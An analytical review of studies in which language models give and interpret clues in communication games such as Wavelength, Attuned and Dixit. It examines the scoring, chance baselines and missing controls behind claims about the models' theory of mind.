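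The same study shows that a weak guesser can make comparisons between clue-givers misleading. People guessed 85% of the targets from one set of written descriptions. On the same descriptions, Gemma-3-4B never ranked the right word first and had it in its top ten only 25% of the time. Candussio and colleagues also collected descriptions from two much stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only the two small models guessed from these. With Gemma-3-4B as the guesser, the right word was in the top ten for 25% of Claude's descriptions, 30% of Gemini's and 30% of the human ones. These similar scores don't show whether the stronger models describe words as well as people do, because Gemma-3-4B fails even on descriptions that people find easy.

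Better evidence on recent models comes from games in which one player describes a picture and another has to find it. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had two players take turns describing and guessing tangrams, which are abstract figures made of simple shapes. Each game lasted 50 turns, with each of ten figures coming up five times. Pairs of people improved from 81% accuracy in the first ten turns to 93% in the last ten, and pairs of GPT-5 copies improved from 56% to 99%. When a person played with GPT-5, accuracy rose only from 54% to about 70%.

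This result is a strong reason not to treat success between copies as evidence of success with people. The copies started badly, so they didn't simply share names for the figures from the outset. They learned to understand each other faster than people did, but the person and the model didn't manage it nearly as well. The model's clues may not explain all of the mixed pair's lower score, because that score also includes the turns on which the person described and GPT-5 guessed.

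One likely cause is the kind of description each player gave. Jones and colleagues used a smaller model to sort the descriptions, and classified 68% of those in human pairs as analogies, such as "the ice skater". In pairs of GPT-5 copies, only 5% were analogies. The rest mostly listed shapes and positions, in nearly 60 words each.

Kommers, Mihai and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models*, found a similar contrast in clues for Dixit cards. For one wintry picture, a human player gave the clue "Let it go", after the song from *Frozen*, and three of the four other players found the card. GLM-4.6V-Flash, one of six open models in the study, gave "A woman in a long blue cloak". The models almost never referred to songs, films or other shared culture, even when the prompt asked for figurative language and allusion. The comparison somewhat favors people, because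 human storytellers choose their own card, often with a clue in mind, while the models were given theirs. In a game without opponents, a plain description is not a disadvantage as long as it is accurate and the guesser can follow it.

Jones and colleagues also tried telling GPT-5 to use analogies and keep its descriptions very short. Its messages became about as long as those in human pairs, and 59% of its partners took it for a person, compared with 12% under the ordinary instructions. Accuracy improved slightly but stayed well below that of human pairs, so copying the style of human clues was evidently not enough to make GPT-5's clues as easy to understand.

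A model can start well with a human partner and then get worse. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, had GPT-5.2 describe 12 baskets, one after another, to a person who had to put them in the same order. In the first of four rounds, these pairs placed 85% of the baskets correctly, compared with 80% for pairs of people. Their accuracy then fell by about 15 percentage points a round, while the human pairs rose above 90%. The model kept adding new words to descriptions that should have been familiar by then, and it sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. Getting the order wrong is a failure to keep track of the task, and is little evidence of whether the model understood its partner.

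The set-up may have contributed. GPT-5.2 couldn't look back at pictures from earlier rounds, and the researchers had switched off its extended reasoning. In a follow-up study, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) gave the model all the earlier pictures and had it play with copies of itself. Accuracy stayed high over five rounds, but the descriptions remained long when the prompt asked only for concise and informative messages. When explicitly told to shorten them, the newer GPT-5.5 used 76% fewer words per round and still placed 97.5% of the baskets correctly in the last round. Nobody has shown that people would have understood those shorter descriptions, which included phrases like "bunny red eye".

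Training a model against a simulated listener has worked better with people than giving it instructions. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) started with Gemma-3-12B, an open model that could already describe photographs. At each turn of a simulated game, Gemma wrote four descriptions of the target picture, and a second model guessed from each. The researchers then trained Gemma to prefer the shortest description that had led to a correct guess. Like the reweighting in WavelengthEval, this method uses a model's guesses to pick out good clues, but it changes the model that gives the clues, so that model no longer has to test a list of candidates every time.

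Vaduguru and colleagues then tested the trained model on people, who had to pick the right picture out of four. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter and the listeners' success rose by 16%. With tangrams, which required some extra preparation of the model, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. A version trained only for correct guesses was more accurate overall, but its messages were much longer and its listeners did not improve over the game. Listeners often misunderstood the short messages from a version trained only for brevity.

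## The Attuned test, in which an opposing team guesses too

In Attuned, the version of Wavelength with two teams, a clue has to bring the teammate closer to the target than the opponents. Ahuja and colleagues, who published the game in April 2026, concluded that models succeed only about a third of the time. How poor that result is depends on how often a sender would succeed if its clues favored neither team. Ahuja and colleagues didn't report that figure, but the rules allow a rough estimate.

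### How a game works

Two teams of two players take turns sending a clue about a target, which is a random point from 0 to 100. The clue can be a short phrase or a longer sentence, and each team makes one guess.

Only the closer team can score. It gets 4 points if its guess is within 2.5 of the target, 3 points within 7.5 and 2 points within 12.5. Beyond 12.5, the opponents still get 1 point for being closer, but the sender's team gets nothing. The first team to reach 20 points wins.

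Suppose the scale runs from "calming" to "stressful" and the target is 70. The teammate guesses 64, a miss of 6. If the opponents guess 78, they miss by 8, so the sender's team scores 3 points and the clue succeeds. If the opponents guess 72, they miss by 2, so they score 4 points and the clue fails, although the teammate understood it just as well. If they guess 76, the teams tie, and the published rules don't cover ties.

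Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the game's 91 scales. Its instructions were to write subjective scales on which people might disagree about where things belong, and on which having read the same story would help. They include "tastes like childhood" to "acquired taste", "a place you'd visit" to "a place you'd live" and "needs a prequel" to "needs a sequel". Guesses probably vary more in Attuned than in WavelengthEval, whose scales are less subjective. That makes the target harder to hit but leaves more room for two teams to interpret a clue differently.

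To give them a reason to do so, Ahuja and colleagues supplied each team with ten short stories that the other team didn't have. The prompt told the players that they and their teammates were fans of these stories. It also suggested mentioning the stories in clues to help the teammate and confuse the opponents, so the models didn't have to come up with the strategy themselves.

If one of the stories has a terrifying ferry crossing in a storm, the clue "the ferry crossing" might lead a teammate to guess 75 on the scale from "calming" to "stressful", while an opponent who pictures an ordinary ferry guesses 35. The clue is excellent if the target is 70, but if the target is 40, the opponents win the round. The sender therefore needs a reference that only the teammate understands, and also has to judge where on the scale the teammate will place it.

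Six models played: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. All could reason before answering. Each team was two copies of the same model, and each pair of models met seven times, for 105 games in total and 35 per model. Each clue and each guess was a separate request that included the current score but nothing about earlier clues, so neither team could learn from previous rounds.

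### The six models' scores

In this table, the MindRead score is the share of a sender's clues on which its own team guessed better than the opponents. The game score is a model's average points per game, out of 20.

| Model | MindRead | Game score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 17.14 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.34 | 17.89 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.34 | 16.03 | 0.51 |
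| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 17.14 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.30 | 15.46 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 14.80 | 0.40 |

Ahuja and colleagues saw no meaningful differences between the MindRead scores, and the number of clues behind them supports that view. They don't report how many rounds the games lasted, but the two teams together scored about 33 points in an average game and at most 4 in a round, so the average game took more than eight rounds. If it took 14, each model gave about 245 clues, and chance alone would typically move its score by about 3 percentage points in either direction. The lowest and highest of six scores could then easily differ by 8 percentage points.

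The win rates differ more, but 35 games is a small sample. If all six models were equally strong, a tournament of this size would still produce a spread of wins at least this wide about 11% of the time. So the table is weak evidence that GPT-5-mini is the best player, and weaker evidence that Claude Haiku 4.5 gives the best clues. The table shows no sign that writing the scales helped Gemini 2.5 Pro or the smaller Gemini model, which have the two lowest scores in every column.

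### How a team wins without giving better clues

GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have the same MindRead score, but one won 66% of its games and the other 51%. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the highest MindRead score and won 54%. Luck may explain some of this, but MindRead scores and win rates would differ even over thousands of games, because a team can also score when the opposing team gives the clue.

Suppose a game lasts 12 rounds, with six clues from each side, and every scoring guess is worth 3 points. Teams A and B each succeed on two of their own clues, which gives both a MindRead score of 0.33 and 6 points. Team A also out-guesses Team B on B's other four clues, for another 12 points. Team B out-guesses Team A on two of A's clues, for 6 more, and nobody scores on A's remaining two. Team A finishes ahead 18 to 12, although the two senders' MindRead scores are equal, and two-thirds of Team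 A's points came from clues meant for Team B.

Points won on opponents' clues probably matter a lot in Attuned. Senders succeeded on about 33% of their clues on average, which left opponents many chances to score. But Ahuja and colleagues don't break down the points by who gave the clue, so it isn't clear where GPT-5-mini got its extra wins. Better guessing is one possibility, but a copy of GPT-5-mini also guesses from GPT-5-mini's clues, so better guessing should have raised its MindRead score too.

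GPT-5-mini may instead have lost fewer points on the clues that failed. If a clue leaves both teams far from the target, the opponents get at most 1 point, but if it leads the opponents to the target, they get 4. The MindRead score counts both as failures, and it doesn't distinguish successes worth 2 points from those worth 4.

Gemini 2.5 Pro won more games than Gemini 2.5 Flash but averaged fewer points. The winner stops at 20, so differences in average score come mostly from lost games. Flash averaged about 13 points in its losses, and Pro about 11.

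### A baseline for clues that favor nobody

If the two teams are equally good at guessing, a sender whose clues mean the same to both will still succeed fairly often, because one guess is usually closer than the other and half the time it will be the teammate's. This sender's score is the no-selectivity baseline. Ahuja and colleagues don't calculate it, so the estimates below are not theirs. They also don't report how often the teams tied or how often a guess landed within 12.5 of the target, both of which are needed to calculate the baseline exactly.

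Another difficulty is that the paper defines the MindRead score in two ways. In the main text, a clue succeeds whenever the sender's team guesses closer to the target than the opponents do. In the appendix, the team must also score 4, 3 or 2 points, which requires a guess within 12.5 of the target. If the target is 80, the teammate guesses 60 and the opponents guess 40, the clue succeeds only under the first definition.

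If every closer guess counts, the baseline is half the share of rounds that don't end in a tie, so it is 0.50 with no ties and 0.40 if 20% of rounds are tied. Differences in guessing skill cancel out in the average over all six models, because whatever one team gains from guessing better, another loses. That average is 0.33, which equals the baseline if about a third of rounds are tied.

Many ties are therefore possible, because models' guesses clustered narrowly in *On the Same Wavelength?*. If two guessers each have a 50% chance of answering 70, a 25% chance of answering 65, and a 25% chance of answering 75, they will match 37.5% of the time. But the models in that study could only answer in multiples of 5, while players in Attuned could give any number. The opposing teams in Attuned were also different models, which may not favor the same numbers.

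If ties were rare, a score of 0.33 under this definition would mean that the clues helped the opponents more than the teammate. That would be odd, since only the teammate had read the stories, but the reason may be that each clue has one guesser on the sender's side and two on the other. Ahuja and colleagues describe a single guess per team but don't explain how the two opponents, who answer separate prompts, produce one guess.

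If the game averaged the opponents' two answers, some of their errors would cancel, and an equally skilled teammate would be closer only 39% of the time, assuming independent errors that follow a bell curve around the target. If it used the better of the two answers, three equally good guessers would each be closest a third of the time, so the baseline would be 0.33, the same as the models' average. Nothing in the paper indicates that the game did either, but a sentence on how it formed the opponents' guess would confirm this.

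**If the team must also score 4, 3 or 2 points**, the baseline depends on p, the chance that a guess lands within 12.5 of the target. Ignore ties, and suppose first that the two teams' guesses are independent. Both miss with probability (1 − p)², so the chance that at least one lands is

1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²

When at least one lands, the closer guess is equally likely to come from either team. The sender's team therefore succeeds with half that probability:

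p − p²/2

Over a whole game, the two teams' guesses are unlikely to be independent, because each clue helps or misleads both teams. In the extreme case, either both guesses are correct or neither is. The chance that at least one is correct is then p, and the baseline falls to p/2.

The true baseline lies between these limits, depending on how much the clues vary. If v is the variance, from clue to clue, of the chance that a guess lands, the baseline is

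p − (p² + v)/2

This equals p − p²/2 when every clue is equally easy, and p/2 when every clue is either certain to work or certain to fail. Clues very likely vary somewhat in difficulty. In *On the Same Wavelength?*, for example, models' accuracy depended noticeably on where the target was, and Qwen3 8B did much worse when the target was near 0.

| Chance that a guess lands (p) | Lowest baseline | Highest baseline |
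|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.150 | 0.255 |
| 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.320 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 0.6 | 0.300 | 0.420 |
| 0.7 | 0.350 | 0.455 |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.480 |

At p = 0.5, the baseline range of 0.25 to 0.375 covers all six scores that Ahuja and colleagues report. At p = 0.3, all six would be above the baseline, which would be evidence that the models favored their teammates. At p = 0.8, all six would be below it, which would have to be due to ties or some advantage for the opponents. The average score of 0.33 is compatible with no selectivity if p is between about 0.42 and 0.66.

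WavelengthEval gives a rough idea of p. When Qwen3 32B guessed from clues that it had written with step-by-step reasoning, its average miss was 12.25 points. If misses follow a bell curve around the target, about 58% of guesses land within 12.5 points of it, and the baseline is between 0.29 and 0.41. The true baseline could be higher because the models in Attuned were newer and mostly stronger than Qwen3 32B, or lower because the scales were more subjective and the senders were also trying to confuse the opposing team. Ties would also lower it.

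The second definition also limits how much a selective sender can gain. However badly the opponents guess, the teammate still has to land within 12.5 of the target, so the score can't exceed p. If p is 0.58 and the two teams' misses are independent, a clue that doubles the opponents' typical miss raises the sender's score from 0.41 to 0.50 under the second definition and from 0.50 to 0.70 under the first. A sender can therefore give clues that strongly favor the teammate and still have a MindRead score that looks mediocre.

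Suppose a reference to a story gave the opponents no information, so that they always guessed 50, but led the teammate to within 10 points of the target. The sender would then succeed about 80% of the time under either definition, failing only when the target was near the middle. The models scored far below this, which is evidence that they didn't turn the stories into a reliable private code, even though the prompt had suggested it.

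Many of the models' successes, perhaps all of them, may have come from rounds in which both teams interpreted the clue the same way and the teammate happened to be closer. The models may therefore have tailored their clues successfully less often than the third of the time that Ahuja and colleagues' wording implies, which would make them even worse at selective communication than the paper suggests. But the results may underestimate how well the models predict a teammate. A sender that knew exactly where its teammate would place every clue could lead the teammate straight to the target and still gain nothing if the opponents interpreted the clue the same way.

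### Why the clues didn't favor the teammate more

Ahuja and colleagues suggest two explanations. In the mistakes they examined, the senders had usually found some connection to the stories but misjudged how the teammate would interpret the clue. They also say the stories may not have provided enough material for selective clues, and propose simulated social interactions as another way to give players a shared past.

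The first explanation rests on their impression of the mistakes, not a count, but it fits what the game requires. In the picture game from the same paper, a reference to a story only has to pick out one card from several, while in Attuned it has to correspond to a number. A teammate who recognizes the stormy ferry crossing may still not know which number the sender meant, because they could remember the fear during the storm and guess 85, or remember the safe arrival and guess 50.

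The second explanation is hard to separate from the first. With only ten stories to draw on, a sender may find nothing that belongs at 37 on a scale from "breakfast food" to "dinner food", and choose a poor reference because no good one exists. Researchers could ask people who have read the stories to write clues for the same targets. If their clues didn't help teammates more than opponents either, the problem would lie in the stories.

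Misjudging the teammate is more surprising here than it would be with a stranger, because the teammate is a copy of the sender and has read the same stories. The sender could in principle estimate the teammate's guess by working out where it would place the clue without the target. Two copies of a model can respond differently to the same prompt, so the estimate would be imperfect, but it would draw on the same associations. Setting the target aside may be the hard part, because a sender that has been given the answer 70 may overestimate how clearly the clue points to 70.

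A simulated guesser that hasn't seen the target, like the one used to reweight clues in WavelengthEval, avoids this problem. The improvement from reweighting grew with the number of candidate clues. In Attuned, a researcher could run two simulated guessers, one with the stories and one without, and choose the clue that brings the first close to the target and leaves the second far from it. Much higher MindRead scores would suggest that the models can generate selective clues but are poor at identifying them.

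Ahuja and colleagues go further and say that the low scores could reflect a general limitation in how current models build and apply a theory of mind. They cite Riemer and colleagues, who argue in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024) that researchers should distinguish literal from functional theory of mind. In Wavelength, literal theory of mind would be an understanding of how strongly a particular partner associates words. Functional theory of mind would be reflected in how far the team's score falls short of what it could have achieved. MindRead records neither directly, since it neither collects a prediction from the sender nor compares the clue with the best one available.

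GPT-5, which had a MindRead score of 0.33 in Attuned, did much better on a different test of applied theory of mind. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues had six models try to make another character hold a particular belief by moving objects and directing people, without talking the character into it. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to beat a group of human participants, though its performance was less robust when the context changed.

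These percentages aren't comparable, because the tasks differ and only one has a human benchmark. But a model that can work out how to change a character's beliefs can apply theory of mind in at least some tasks. Its difficulty in Attuned may be specific to predicting where someone will place a phrase on a vague scale, or to doing so for two audiences at once. It may also be partly an artefact of how the game is scored.

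### The missing controls

The most useful addition would be a set of games without stories. If MindRead scores stayed around 0.33, the models would have gained nothing from their private knowledge, while a drop to 0.20 would suggest that they had gained a good deal from it. Giving both teams the same ten stories would be an even closer comparison, because the prompts would be equally long and the senders would have the same material to write about.

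A researcher could also show every clue to two copies of one model, one with the sender's stories and one without, and compare their errors. Any consistent difference would come from the stories, not from guessing skill or the number of opponents. In the actual games, the opponents have read different material from the teammate and are also different models. A teammate that is a copy of the sender may understand a clue better because it shares the sender's habits, which would raise the MindRead score even if the sender did not reason about the opponents. Ahuja and colleagues made a broadly similar comparison in the picture game, where they subtracted the other players' success rate from the partner's.

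The researchers could resolve some of the uncertainty without running new games. The existing records should contain every guess, so they could be used to calculate p, the tie rate and the score under both definitions. The researchers could also report how far each team missed by on average. A 5-point difference between the teammates' and the opponents' average misses would be informative even if it rarely changed which team was closer.

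Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human comparison. Two strangers who had just read the ten stories would be a fairer comparison than two old friends, who share far more than that. Without human scores, there is no way to tell whether 0.37 is weak or about the best anyone could do with this material. Human opponents would also be informative, because people's guesses vary more than models' do and ties would probably be less common.

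Letting the players remember earlier rounds would bring the test closer to the party game. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) argues that success at Wavelength depends on knowing your teammate and recognizing what your teammate knows about you. Players develop this understanding by comparing the clue, the target and the guess after each round. In one example, a person places prompt engineering near the "underrated skill" end of a scale because they have struggled with it and imagine the AI giving the clue would agree it is hard. Once the target is revealed, the person can correct their idea of the AI and discuss where it went wrong.

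That argument comes from the writers' own games and from watching strangers play, not from measuring how much reviewing rounds helps. But Attuned does leave out such reviews, so a sender that repeatedly misjudges its teammate never learns about it, and neither side learns which stories the other finds memorable. The low scores therefore come from repeated first attempts at communicating. In the picture game, remembering the previous three rounds improved the clues of two of the three models that Ahuja and colleagues tested with and without memory.

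The models are also dated. Ahuja and colleagues note that newer ones appeared after their experiments, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of Attuned with them. Results from other social games suggest that the findings may not carry over to newer models. *Agent Island* ranks 49 models on 999 multiplayer games of cooperation, conflict and persuasion. GPT-5.5 came first with a skill rating of 5.64, and GPT-5.2 came second with 3.10. Those games reward many abilities besides choosing clues, so the ratings don't predict a MindRead score, but they show how much can change between successive models from one company.

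Rerunning Attuned would take some work. As of June 2026, *Beneath the Surface Environments* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026), the public code release, included instructions for running two of the paper's other tests but not Attuned. The paper does print the prompts, the scoring rules and 19 of the 91 scales, which is enough to build a close copy. Anyone building one will have to decide what happens in a tie and how two opponents settle on one guess, and both decisions will affect the scores.

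## Using knowledge that only a teammate shares

Ahuja and colleagues built Visual Allusions, a picture game in which a shared story has to help a teammate recognize a card rather than place a point on a scale. The game follows the rules of Dixit but uses a new deck of 156 cards. An image generator made the cards, each showing a surreal scene with four randomly chosen things, such as animals, vehicles and household objects.

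Four models usually play, so the sender scores 3 points if one or two of the other three find its card. The first player to reach 30 points wins.

A clue is *obvious* if every guesser finds the card, *obscure* if none does, and *just-right* if some but not all do. These labels depend only on the votes, so a witty clue can still be obvious. For example, GPT-5 wrote "Too many heads of department" for a card showing a many-headed dragon, and every guesser found the card.

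### A tournament without stories

In the first experiment, seven models played 100 games, with four different models in each game. They had no stories and no memory of earlier rounds. A player was the sender 3.72 times per game on average, so a perfect sender would have earned about 11.2 points in that role.

Before comparing the models, it helps to know how often guessers would split by luck. Suppose each of the three has the same chance q of finding the card, independently of the others. All three find it with probability q³ and none does with probability (1 − q)³, so the chance of a just-right result is

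1 − q³ − (1 − q)³ = 3q(1 − q)

If q is 0.84, 59% of clues are obvious and 40% are just-right. Gemini 2.5 Pro's actual figures were 59% and 37.6%. The "by luck" column below repeats this calculation for each model, using the value of q that reproduces that model's share of obvious clues. The other columns come from Ahuja and colleagues' results.

| Model | Obvious | Obscure | Just-right | Just-right by luck | Sender score |
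|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 52% | 8% | 40% | 47% | 4.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 3% | 38% | 40% | 4.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 2% | 26% | 28% | 2.74 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72% | 4% | 24% | 28% | 2.74 |
| GPT-5 | 75% | 1% | 24% | 25% | 2.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 3% | 23% | 25% | 2.47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 76% | 2% | 23% | 24% | 2.42 |

Every model did slightly worse than chance, probably because clues vary in difficulty and guessers tend to agree on the very easy and very hard ones. A just-right clue was therefore not necessarily aimed at anyone.

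Under the formula, a split is most likely, at 75%, when each guesser has a 50% chance of finding the card. A sender that judged difficulty perfectly but had no idea who would understand its clues could therefore earn about 8.4 out of 11.2 points. The models earned only 2.4 to 4.3, mainly because their clues were too easy. Gemma-3-27B, the only model that didn't reason before answering, scored highest and gave the most obscure clues, so it may have benefited from being vague.

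Even guessers who voted at random among the three cards they hadn't played would split 67% of the time. Kommers and colleagues found in pilot studies that completely ambiguous clues often counted as successes because somebody guessed right by chance, so they switched to rating the clues. Balepur, Nguyen and Ki (2025) point out in *Can They Dixit?* that a meaningless clue is riskier in a full game, because another player may have a card that happens to fit it better and attracts most of the votes.

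Win rates are even less informative about clues. Gemini 2.5 Flash won 40% of its games although 72% of its clues were obvious, while Gemma-3-27B won 26%. Senders failed most of the time, and each failure gave every other player 2 points. Between 60% and 65% of each model's points must have come from other senders' failures, because that share remains after subtracting the points for successful clues, correct guesses and misleading cards.

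### Other studies of Dixit

Models also gave overly easy clues in other versions of the game. In *DIXITWORLD* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), six models played in groups of four, and senders scored nothing on over 78% of their turns. Gemma-3-27B was again the best sender, succeeding on 32% of its turns. As in WavelengthEval, a model that read clues well didn't necessarily give good ones. GPT-4o was the best of the six at finding the right card in a separate multiple-choice test, with 75.6% accuracy, but succeeded on only 19% of its turns as sender.

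A clue's success also depends on who is guessing. Mo and colleagues showed models' clues to people, who found the card 71.6% of the time. If every clue had been equally hard, some but not all of three independent guessers with that accuracy would have found the card on 61% of clues. The true figure would be lower because clues vary in difficulty, but some clues that are obvious to models might still split a group of people.

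Balepur and colleagues played three games against GPT-4o mini. The model averaged 22.0 points, compared with 30.3, 25.7 and 20.3 for the three researchers. Human clues averaged 3.57 tokens, or word fragments, and included "Rapunzel" and "Marceline from Adventure Time". Models' clues averaged 11.02 tokens and included "Child reaching for the moon". The prompt may have contributed to this difference, because it explained the scoring but then called for a sentence or phrase that "describes this image". The researchers may also have known which references their colleagues would recognize, and they acknowledge that the study doesn't fully account for shared knowledge.

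A different prompt can make clues much less literal. Kommers and colleagues first gave six open models only the rules, a length limit and the goal of being understood by some players. Two smaller Gemini models, which had been checked against human raters, judged 28% of Gemma-3-27B's clues and 93% of GLM-4.6V-Flash's to be too specific, compared with 2% of human clues. A second prompt asked the models to consider how other players would interpret the clue, to prefer figurative language and to aim to be understood by two of the four guessers. Under this prompt, 98% of Gemma-3-27B's clues were rated suitably ambiguous, about the same as for human clues. The prompt changed three things at once, so the improvement may have had little to do with considering other players.

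Under the second prompt, GLM-4.6V-Flash's clues were more figurative than people's, but 12% were still too specific. The prompt also didn't change how rarely the models used cultural references, which appeared in 3.9% of their clues and 43% of people's.

Cultural references suit Dixit because people have seen different films and read different books. These references would probably be less useful among language models, which have learned from much of the same text, so researchers have to create a difference between the guessers.

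### Measuring whether the partner understood

In an earlier experiment, *Know your audience*, Singh, Saxe and colleagues (2022) created such a difference by limiting what one listener could see. They trained a speaker model to describe one of four pictures to two listeners. The listeners were copies of the same model, but one saw the pictures in color and the other in grayscale. The speaker earned a reward of 1 when only the first listener found the picture, −1 when only the second did, and 0 otherwise. It also received a small penalty for length.

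Before training, the speaker described one picture as "the yellow jacket with a black hood", but after training it wrote only "yellow". When the second listener saw blurred pictures instead, the speaker learned to write "a hooded jacket", because blurring hides shapes but leaves most of the color visible. Training a speaker with only one listener didn't produce this specialization.

On pictures of clothing, training against the grayscale listener produced a gap of 42 percentage points between the two listeners' accuracy, compared with 17 points for the best prompt Singh and colleagues tested. On ordinary photographs, the gap was 16 points with training and 2 with the best prompt. The color listener also did worse on these photographs than before training, because color alone often isn't enough to identify a photograph.

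The speaker learned this from rewards, without any description of its listeners. It needed thousands of training steps, while people can adapt within a few exchanges. The listeners also differed in eyesight rather than knowledge. Still, the experiment shows that a speaker can communicate selectively without reasoning about what anyone knows, so a selective clue does not prove that the speaker has a theory of mind.

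To measure selectivity in Visual Allusions, Ahuja and colleagues defined the *Spark coefficient*. It compares how often two partners find each other's cards with how often the other players find them. For partners A and B and other players C and D, the calculation is

Lift(A→B) = B's success rate on A's clues − average success rate of C and D on A's clues

Spark(A, B) = [Lift(A→B) + Lift(B→A)] / 2

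Suppose A gives ten clues. B finds the card eight times, C five times and D three times, so the lift is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. On ten clues from B, A finds the card seven times, C six times and D four times, for a lift of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The Spark coefficient is the average, 0.3. It would be 1 if the partners always understood each other and the other players never understood them, and −1 in the opposite case.

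A sender can have a perfect score and a Spark coefficient of 0. This happens if exactly one guesser finds the card each time, but B, C and D do so equally often. Every clue is then just-right, but the partner has no advantage overall. Obvious clues also add nothing to the coefficient, since everyone finds the card.

### Ten stories in common

In the main test of selective communication, two copies of a model played against two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash. As in Attuned, the partners had ten short stories that the others hadn't seen, and the prompt suggested using them in clues. The prompt also told each partner which player shared the stories.

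For Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of obvious clues was 30% to 50% lower with the stories than without them, so a model that had given 60 obvious clues out of 100 would now give between 30 and 42. Their scores as senders were still only about half the maximum, which is less than a sender could earn by judging difficulty perfectly without aiming clues at anyone.

The best example came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose a card with a turkey on it and wrote "The family meeting was even more awkward than I remembered." One of the shared stories involves a Thanksgiving dinner, so the partner could connect the awkward meeting to the dinner and the dinner to the turkey. The clue doesn't mention anything visible on the card, so the other players, who didn't know the story, couldn't understand it.

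Many other clues referred to a story but also gave the card away to players who didn't know it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's clue "Fred says we're making good time, despite the jellyfish" failed to single out the model's partner, because a player who has never heard of Fred can still look for a jellyfish. The sender of such a clue has found something the partner knows, but hasn't checked what a player without the stories could work out from the rest of the clue.

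References to unfamiliar stories could make the game harder for everyone, so a drop in obvious clues doesn't show that the partner was the one who understood. The Spark coefficients help tell these cases apart. Ahuja and colleagues found that some were significantly above zero, though fairly low.

But they calculated the coefficient only for games with shared stories, so other explanations are possible. As in Attuned, the partner was a copy of the sender and may have understood it better for that reason. The partner may also have been a better guesser than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Subtracting the coefficient for the same players without stories would remove both effects.

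### Learning from earlier rounds

People playing Dixit can notice who laughed at a reference and who looked blank. To test whether models learn from results, Ahuja and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each play against two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, without stories. Each of the three played 20 games with no memory and 20 in which the players remembered the last three rounds.

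| Sender | Just-right, no memory | Just-right, memory | Obvious, no memory | Obvious, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 17% | 91% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 19% | 92% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 7% | 93% | 90% |

With memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro's win rate rose from 20% to 75% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 25% to 65%, while GPT-5's fell from 52.5% to 25%. Twenty games are too few to measure these changes precisely, but the larger share of just-right clues suggests that two of the models learned to give somewhat harder clues.

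Obvious clues are more common here than in the tournament partly because only two players guess, so fewer have to succeed for a clue to count as obvious. The two guessers are also copies of the same model and may often choose the same card, which gives the sender fewer chances to split them.

It is harder to discover that another player knows the same stories. Ahuja and colleagues gave the same set of stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, and none to the copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash they played with. In some games, the researchers told the two models in the prompt that they shared the stories. In others, they told each model only that it was a fan of the stories, which were relatively niche, and that the other players might not know them. All players remembered the last three rounds.

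The researchers had the models name any story they had used for a clue, and counted how many clues referred to one. They also searched the models' written reasoning for signs that a model knew another player had the same stories.

| Sender | Told that the stories are shared | Clues using a story | Signs of awareness | Sender score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 0.96 | 0.96 | 5.4 |
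| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 0.83 | 0.05 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0.93 | 0.91 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | No | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.2 |

When the prompt didn't mention that the stories were shared, neither model seemed to infer it. GPT-5 mostly stopped using the stories, which was reasonable if it assumed nobody else knew them. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept using them and scored slightly higher than before. Ahuja and colleagues think the stories influenced its clues without the model inferring why they might be useful.

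Gemini 2.5 Pro may have succeeded because GPT-5 recognized the references, or because the references made Gemini's clues vaguer and split the guessers by luck. The reported results don't include a Spark coefficient for these games, which would help distinguish the two explanations. Under either explanation, Gemini's score of 6.0 is poor evidence that it understood what GPT-5 knew.

The models also had different amounts of evidence to learn from. Because players take turns as sender, the last three rounds contain at most one clue from each player. GPT-5 would usually have seen a story-based clue from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A recognizable reference to a niche story is strong evidence that the sender has read it, so GPT-5 could then have given Gemini 2.5 Pro a story-based clue too, but it rarely did.

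Gemini 2.5 Pro had less evidence to work with, because only a fifth of GPT-5's clues used a story. It could sometimes see whether GPT-5 had found its card, but one correct vote is weak evidence that GPT-5 knows the story. Suppose GPT-5 would find the card 90% of the time if it knew the story and 50% of the time if it didn't. A correct vote then multiplies the odds that it knows the story by only 1.8. Several correct votes would be stronger evidence, but Gemini couldn't remember enough rounds to collect them.

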